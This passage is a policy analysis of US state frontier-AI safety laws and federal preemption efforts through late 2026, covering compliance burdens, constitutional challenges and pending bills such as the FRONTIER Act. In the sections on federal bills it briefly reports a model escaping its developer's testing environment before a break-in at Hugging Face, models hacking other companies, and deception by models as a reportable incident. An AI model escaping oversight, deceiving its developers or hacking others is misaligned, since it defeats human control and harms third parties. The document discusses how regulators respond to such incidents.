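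CSIS argues that states are useful test beds and that their work should inform federal law. California's 2024 bill, for example, included a shutdown requirement, which none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has. According to CSIS, the House draft of June 2026 took its main duties for frontier developers from the state laws. It combined them with a three-year preemption of state laws, which Roll Call reported. This supports the claim that state laws give Congress a reason to legislate and a text to start from. But the draft is not law, and much of the pressure on Congress comes from companies that are more interested in preemption than in new duties.

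The states have not been very good at experimenting. New York agreed to adopt the text of California's SB 53 in December 2025, before that law took effect, so it could not have learned from the results. CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", with other states settling on the version that had caused the least controversy. The Illinois audit is the main experiment still under way, but its first results will not arrive before 2028, and if Congress overrides it sooner, nobody will learn whether it worked.

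State attorneys general can also enforce the law now, as California is doing against OpenAI. But that lawsuit relies on general consumer and nuisance law, so it gives Congress a good reason to preserve the ordinary powers of attorneys general and a weaker reason to keep separate state statutes on frontier AI.

Supporters can add that Congress can correct any state that goes too far. An article on the legal blog Notice & Comment counters that Congress has little capacity to notice and undo states' attempts to extend their own power. That worry is reasonable for obscure rules, but it applies less to three well-known statutes that regulate some of the country's richest companies, which have lobbyists in Washington.

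### Is there a patchwork?

Few of the more than 1,000 state AI bills that opponents cite concern frontier models, and only three states have enacted frontier laws. Frontier developers must obey many other state AI laws, so the larger number is relevant to their total legal costs. But repealing all three frontier laws would leave almost all state AI laws in place.

A company can largely comply with the three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier sections, tries this in 2028. It publishes one framework, because all three states require it to cover the same subjects, and puts its risk summaries in the machine-readable form that Illinois requires. It reports incidents within 72 hours of when its staff first have reason to believe one has occurred, which also meets California's 15-day deadline. It hires one auditor. None of these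 steps violates another state's law.

The method does not work for filings, because each state requires its own. Larkspur would have to send an incident report to four offices, two of them in Illinois, and register separately in New York and Illinois. This would be a minor nuisance for a company with $800 million in revenue.

Penalties are a bigger problem. If Larkspur broke one promise in its shared framework, each state could fine it for the same conduct. The combined maximum would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one:

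$1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

Enforcers in three states could also interpret an ambiguous promise differently, and Larkspur cannot follow the strictest interpretation until it knows what that is. New York's new office may add its own rules. But no state yet requires something that another prohibits.

CSIS's comparison found that frontier rules impose similar duties, such as publishing a framework and assessing risks, but differ in which companies, models and harms they cover. This supports the opponents less than it first seems to, because the comparison includes Europe's code of practice and the vetoed SB 1047. The three enacted state laws share the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk.

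The finding is more useful as a warning about future laws. Michigan's bill would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous year. That could include companies whose revenue or models are too small to trigger the full duties in the other three states. If several states chose their own thresholds, the opponents' description would become accurate.

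Opponents' two main complaints, that rules differ from state to state and that one state can set policy for everyone, are in tension. If every company follows the strictest state's rule, the country has a single standard, but one state has written it. At present, the second complaint is stronger.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, and none of the three frontier AI laws does so. Courts can also strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Some courts also reject laws that directly control transactions in other states, as a federal appeals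 court did in 2025 with a Minnesota law on insulin prices.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in stalls too small for them to turn around. Farmers in other states objected that they would have to rebuild their barns to comply. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits.

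The pork ban was far more expensive than the frontier laws seem to be. Perault and Ramaswamy put its cost at $290 million to $348 million. The highest estimate for New York's stricter 2025 draft was about $416,000 per company in the first year, or roughly $2.1 million for five large developers:

5 × $416,000 ≈ $2.1 million

Chatbots produced that estimate, and it covers only one state, but the true figure would have to be about 140 times higher to match even the lower pork figure. Some opponents accept that the courts are unlikely to help them. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants federal authority over AI, describes the pork decision as part of a judicial retreat and concludes that Congress and the executive branch must act instead.

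Unlike a pig farmer, who can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, an AI developer would find it very expensive to train a separate model for each state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can tell where its users are. A company can block Californians from its website, but it cannot control where people use a model once it has published the weights. These difficulties would be a serious objection to a law that required changes to the model itself, but they matter less for disclosure laws, because a developer can publish the same document for everyone.

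Requiring a framework or an incident report puts little burden on commerce. The Illinois audit is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it costs more and would mostly examine work done in other states. California is less vulnerable because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Even the Illinois audit would probably survive a challenge, unless its cost proved very large or its benefits negligible.

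### Conflict with federal authority

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma because it interfered with Congress's sanctions program. Opponents of frontier laws have no comparable federal statute to cite. The pork producers also lacked one, and the Court noted that Congress had not yet passed a law that might displace California's.

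*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is a more helpful precedent for opponents. California required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, and the Court struck down the law because it conflicted with the president's agreements with foreign governments. But a president's preference for light regulation at home is not such an agreement. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

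The three duties also leave room for federal rules. Developers can redact their frameworks to protect national security, and California can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. The audit is again the most likely to conflict with federal law. If an Illinois auditor asked for the classified results of a federal test, federal secrecy law would prevail, which would limit what the auditor could see without invalidating the whole audit requirement.

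### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A First Amendment challenge is the most serious legal threat to the state frontier laws, but it is a poor argument for federal regulation, since the amendment applies to Congress too. A federal copy of California's SB 53 would face the same challenge.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests that courts apply to laws compelling speech. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It allows a state to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. A middle test for commercial speech requires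 that the law directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Most other laws that compel speech must pass strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to a California social media law. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes, the law required companies to report how their terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges objected that the law made companies address politically fraught topics in categories the state had chosen, but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies.

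A ruling from the same court on November 9, 2026 is more worrying for SB 53. It concerned two California climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court allowed the state to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and energy use under SB 253, because these were facts relevant to investors, but found that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional. SB 261 applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes its main duty as publishing a report on climate-related risks and the steps the company would take to reduce them.

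According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit objected that SB 261, California's climate-risk disclosure law, required predictions about an uncertain future and "value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject". The safety framework required by SB 53 is uncomfortably close to that. People also disagree about catastrophic risks from AI, and SB 53 requires a large developer to explain which capabilities could pose such a risk, using the state's definition of catastrophe, and to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model.

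California would have a better defense for SB 53 than it had for SB 261. Under SB 53, a developer's framework describes the procedures it uses for a product it sells, and business customers can use the framework to compare suppliers. The developer also chooses its own tests and thresholds. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because on its face the law requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. A court might therefore uphold the requirement to describe procedures but strike down the requirement to publish risk assessments, which is probably the part of all three laws most vulnerable to legal challenge.

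Incident reports are the safest of the three duties because they mostly describe past events in the company's own operations and go to officials in confidence. Reports of deception by a model are an exception, because the developer has to judge whether the event materially increased catastrophic risk. Audits fall somewhere in between. They largely involve a factual question, whether the company kept its promises, but Illinois also makes the company publish an outsider's criticism of it.

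Another case that may soon clarify the law is the challenge by Elon Musk's xAI to AB 2013, a California law that requires summaries of the data used to train AI systems. A federal judge applied the middle test and refused to block the law in March 2026, but warned that xAI might still win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect the frontier laws in all three states. A win for California would not settle whether those laws survive, because a summary of training data is more factual than a forecast of catastrophe.

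Companies that opposed SB 1047 may have reason not to press the speech argument too far. In the climate case, the court said California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly. By the same reasoning, a state that could not make developers publish their views on risk might instead require particular tests or ban unreasonably dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have done.

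## Has Washington overridden the state laws?

As of early December 2026, Washington has not overridden the state laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no law overriding them, and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws cannot do so by itself. The most developed bill that would override them is the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

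In 2025, supporters of preemption offered almost no federal rules in exchange for the state laws they wanted to remove. By the summer of 2026, some of them were offering federal duties stricter than those in the state laws.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws seen as "facilitating" AI. It would have suspended state rules on hiring software and chatbots, and any on frontier models, without replacing them with federal safety duties.

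Republican leaders used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Senate's rules require every part of such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. To get a share of $500 million in new broadband money, a state would have had to suspend its AI laws. Opponents warned that the wording might also endanger states' shares of an existing $42 billion broadband program.

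The plan split Republicans. Many governors and state attorneys general objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

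In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to override the state laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump called publicly for a single federal standard. The leaders gave up in early December, still without an agreed standard to replace the state laws.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order on December 11, days after the second attempt failed. An executive order binds only federal agencies, so each part of this one depended on a power he does not control.

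The order created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal lawyers need a constitutional or statutory ground to have a law struck down. The order also required the Commerce Department to list the state laws that the department considered too burdensome. The list has no legal force, but it could guide the lawsuits and the funding decisions.

The administration's funding threat was aimed mainly at leftover broadband money. Congress controls federal spending, and an administration can attach only the conditions Congress allows, so a state that lost money over its AI law would have had a good reason to sue. As of June 2026, ABC News had found no sign that the administration had withheld any grants over state AI laws.

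The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether federal rules could override state ones. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and Congress has given neither agency clear authority over frontier models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order.

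The main court fight so far has been over Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) calls "the test case". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional. The administration could count this as a partial success, although Colorado politicians had been trying to rewrite the law since they passed it. The case has little bearing on SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination.

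The order did not deter states from passing frontier laws either. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its stricter law the following summer.

The order also asked White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, and they published it in March 2026. They recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their laws on matters such as child safety and fraud. They also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. For frontier developers, this was close to the 2025 offer, because it would have removed their duties under state law and put nothing comparable in their place.

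### What Mythos changed

A month later Anthropic announced Mythos, the model it restricted because of its hacking ability. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. He writes that Mythos led some of them to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and even about licensing models before release, as the government does with drugs. Trump's June 2 order provided only for a voluntary program in which the National Security Agency would lead tests of models' offensive hacking abilities.

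Ten days later the administration went much further with its export controls on Anthropic. Bullock writes that the ban on foreign users forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, from the public entirely. He objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, but he takes no firm position on whether the danger justified the action.

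This episode weakens the claim that federal control would be lighter or more predictable than state control. None of the three state laws lets an official take a model off the market, but the federal government did so within days, under a president who had campaigned against state rules as too burdensome. The episode also gave companies a reason to want a federal statute, which could limit what the executive branch may do to them.

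In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to back it, and wrote that Mythos's hacking ability was one of her reasons.

### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on June 4. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covers schools, jobs and research as well as frontier models. Its frontier-model provisions adopt most of the duties in the state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, release transparency reports and report incidents within 15 days.

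The draft goes beyond the states in two ways. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have had to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also requires an audit every six months by a federally licensed organization. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, while an Illinois auditor only checks whether the company kept its promises.

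Violations of the draft could cost up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. Under SB 53, the same breach could cost $1 million if a court treated it as a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may be less strict than the states', because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation and do not clearly limit the total for a continuing one, but this difference seems unlikely to matter much.

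In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce laws of general application and rules governing models once they are in use.

Most of the dispute was over that wording. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that ignored fraud, deepfakes and harm to young people's mental health. The complaint is fair if the draft would have removed state laws on those subjects, but much weaker if it would have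 removed only the three frontier laws.

It was unclear which state laws the draft would have overridden. Bullock points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no precedent to follow. A rule on how a company offers a chatbot to children would probably have survived, but one that made the company change how it trains or tests the chatbot might not have. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but concluded that its preemption made it harmful overall. He would have accepted federal frontier rules that replaced the states' frontier laws and left their other laws alone.

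### How the July bill grew out of the draft

The FRONTIER Act of July 23 is close to that trade. Its sponsors rewrote the frontier part of the June draft and separated it from the sections on schools, jobs and research. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) confirms that they developed it "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework". The two texts also share several definitions and the scheme of licensed auditors. Three members from each party introduced the bill.

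The new preemption clause covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle it, and incident reporting. States would keep their child safety laws. They could also still apply consumer protection and privacy laws to the use of AI, as long as these did not impose duties on how developers build, test or release models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause no longer has a three-year limit, so these state laws would permanently lose their duties on the three subjects.

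The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would classify developers by both revenue and spending. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It counts as very large above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds would cover a heavily funded company with modest sales, which the states' $500 million revenue test misses. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks, and very large ones would also need a licensed organization to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

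A new official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can comply with a framework that promises very little. Bullock cites xAI's "barebones" framework as an example. He argues that the Commerce Department can write better technical rules than any state agency could, but concedes that it might not try very hard, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Under a permanent ceiling, states could not make up for weak federal rules, so much of the bill's value depends on who runs the department.

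The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a power that no state has, to suspend a model's release, internal use or even development if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the developer could challenge it in court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds by any other means. This rule looks like a response to the Fable episode, because it would replace improvised restrictions with a procedure that includes a hearing.

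OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. The incident is very unlikely to have shaped the text, but it helped the sponsors argue for the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

#### Gaps in the trade

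The rewrite won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now backs the bill because of its narrower preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the same change in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

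The bill's text supports some of that caution. Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, because the bill sets no later date for it. But developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. For up to a year, California could not enforce its own framework requirement and the federal one would not yet apply. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that kept each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

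The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The threshold would need to fall as training becomes more efficient, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are already below it. It is also unclear whether a state could regulate models below the threshold. Parts of the preemption clause refer to any "AI model", but the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models, so a court could read the clause either way.

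The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and California might argue that the duties it enacted in 2025 are not new. The sponsors plainly intended to displace those duties, but a summary from a congressional office is not legally binding. Clearer wording would avoid a lawsuit over this.

The June draft protected whistleblowers, including contractors, but only if they reported violations of federal law. The July bill has no such protection. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this odd, because the bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, so an employee could report one this way and then be fired for it. SB 53's whistleblower clause would probably survive, since it concerns none of the three subjects that the bill reserves for Washington.

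### Two later plans

The Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, which would offer safety advocates more than a disclosure law does, but it would also override state AI laws.

The House plan of November 19 takes the opposite approach to state law. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could set stricter rules. The plan comes from two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, who wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards. It calls for safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs cited the summer's incidents, saying that companies write their own rules while their models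 hack other companies. The three have not introduced a bill, so the details could still change.

| Plan | Safety duties for developers | Enforcement | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | None comparable to the states' | Existing agencies | Overrides them |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Frameworks, reports, licensed audits every six months | Up to $1 million a day | Suspends them for three years |
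| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar, with minimum standards for frameworks | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Permanently overrides their rules on disclosure, audits and incidents |
| Senate draft, September | Models must be safe enough for release | Power to block a model | Overrides them |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Frameworks, reports, outside checks | Civil penalties; emergency power | Leaves them in place and lets states go further |

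### What would happen to the Illinois audit

The Illinois audit requirement illustrates why the type of preemption matters. Suppose Congress enacted one of the House plans on March 1, 2027. Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier sections, has $800 million in annual revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. Illinois law would require it to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

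| Type of preemption | Illinois audit | Federal audit of Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary freeze (June draft) | Suspended until March 1, 2030 | Every six months, starting by March 1, 2028 and ending on March 1, 2030 |
| Ceiling (FRONTIER Act) | Permanently unenforceable | Every year, starting by March 1, 2028 |
| Floor (SAFE AI Act) | Starts on January 1, 2028, as planned | Depends on the final bill |

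Under the freeze, Larkspur would face about four federal audits, all stricter than the Illinois one. Unless Congress renewed them, the federal audit requirement and the preemption would then lapse on the same day, and the Illinois requirement would revive. Illinois might argue that it could keep part of its audit during the freeze, because checking reports on released models concerns what happens after deployment.

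The ceiling would change little for Larkspur. The FRONTIER Act describes its yearly audit in much the same words as the Illinois law, and Larkspur is too small to need the licensed assessment as well. Illinois would lose more. Its attorney general could sign up to receive the audit reports and sue under the federal law, but its legislators could no longer improve the audit, for example by limiting how many years a company may keep the same auditor.

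If federal law set only a minimum standard, Larkspur might have to comply with both federal and Illinois law. One audit could probably meet both requirements, since Illinois accepts a federal standard with equivalent audits. If the federal audit were weaker, Larkspur would still need the stronger audit that Illinois requires.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026) predicts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the election will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

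Preemption without federal duties, as in the 2025 moratorium, now has very little chance of passing. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and they have no obvious reason to give up state laws for nothing. A federal floor like the SAFE AI Act has better prospects in committee than before. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, far more than the Democrats have.

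Democrats are also divided. Trahan and Scott Peters of California want a single national standard, while Jacobs and Beyer want states to be free to go further. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act, which he considered imperfect but able to pass. If Congress enacts a law before 2029, it will most likely be a similar compromise that imposes serious federal duties, as Democrats want, and preempts some state law, as Trump and the industry want.

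Congress is at least as likely to pass no law at all, which would favor the states because their laws stay in force unless Congress acts. Supporters of preemption have to assemble a majority, which their opponents only have to prevent. Whatever the result of the election, the Justice Department can still challenge a state law in court without asking Congress.
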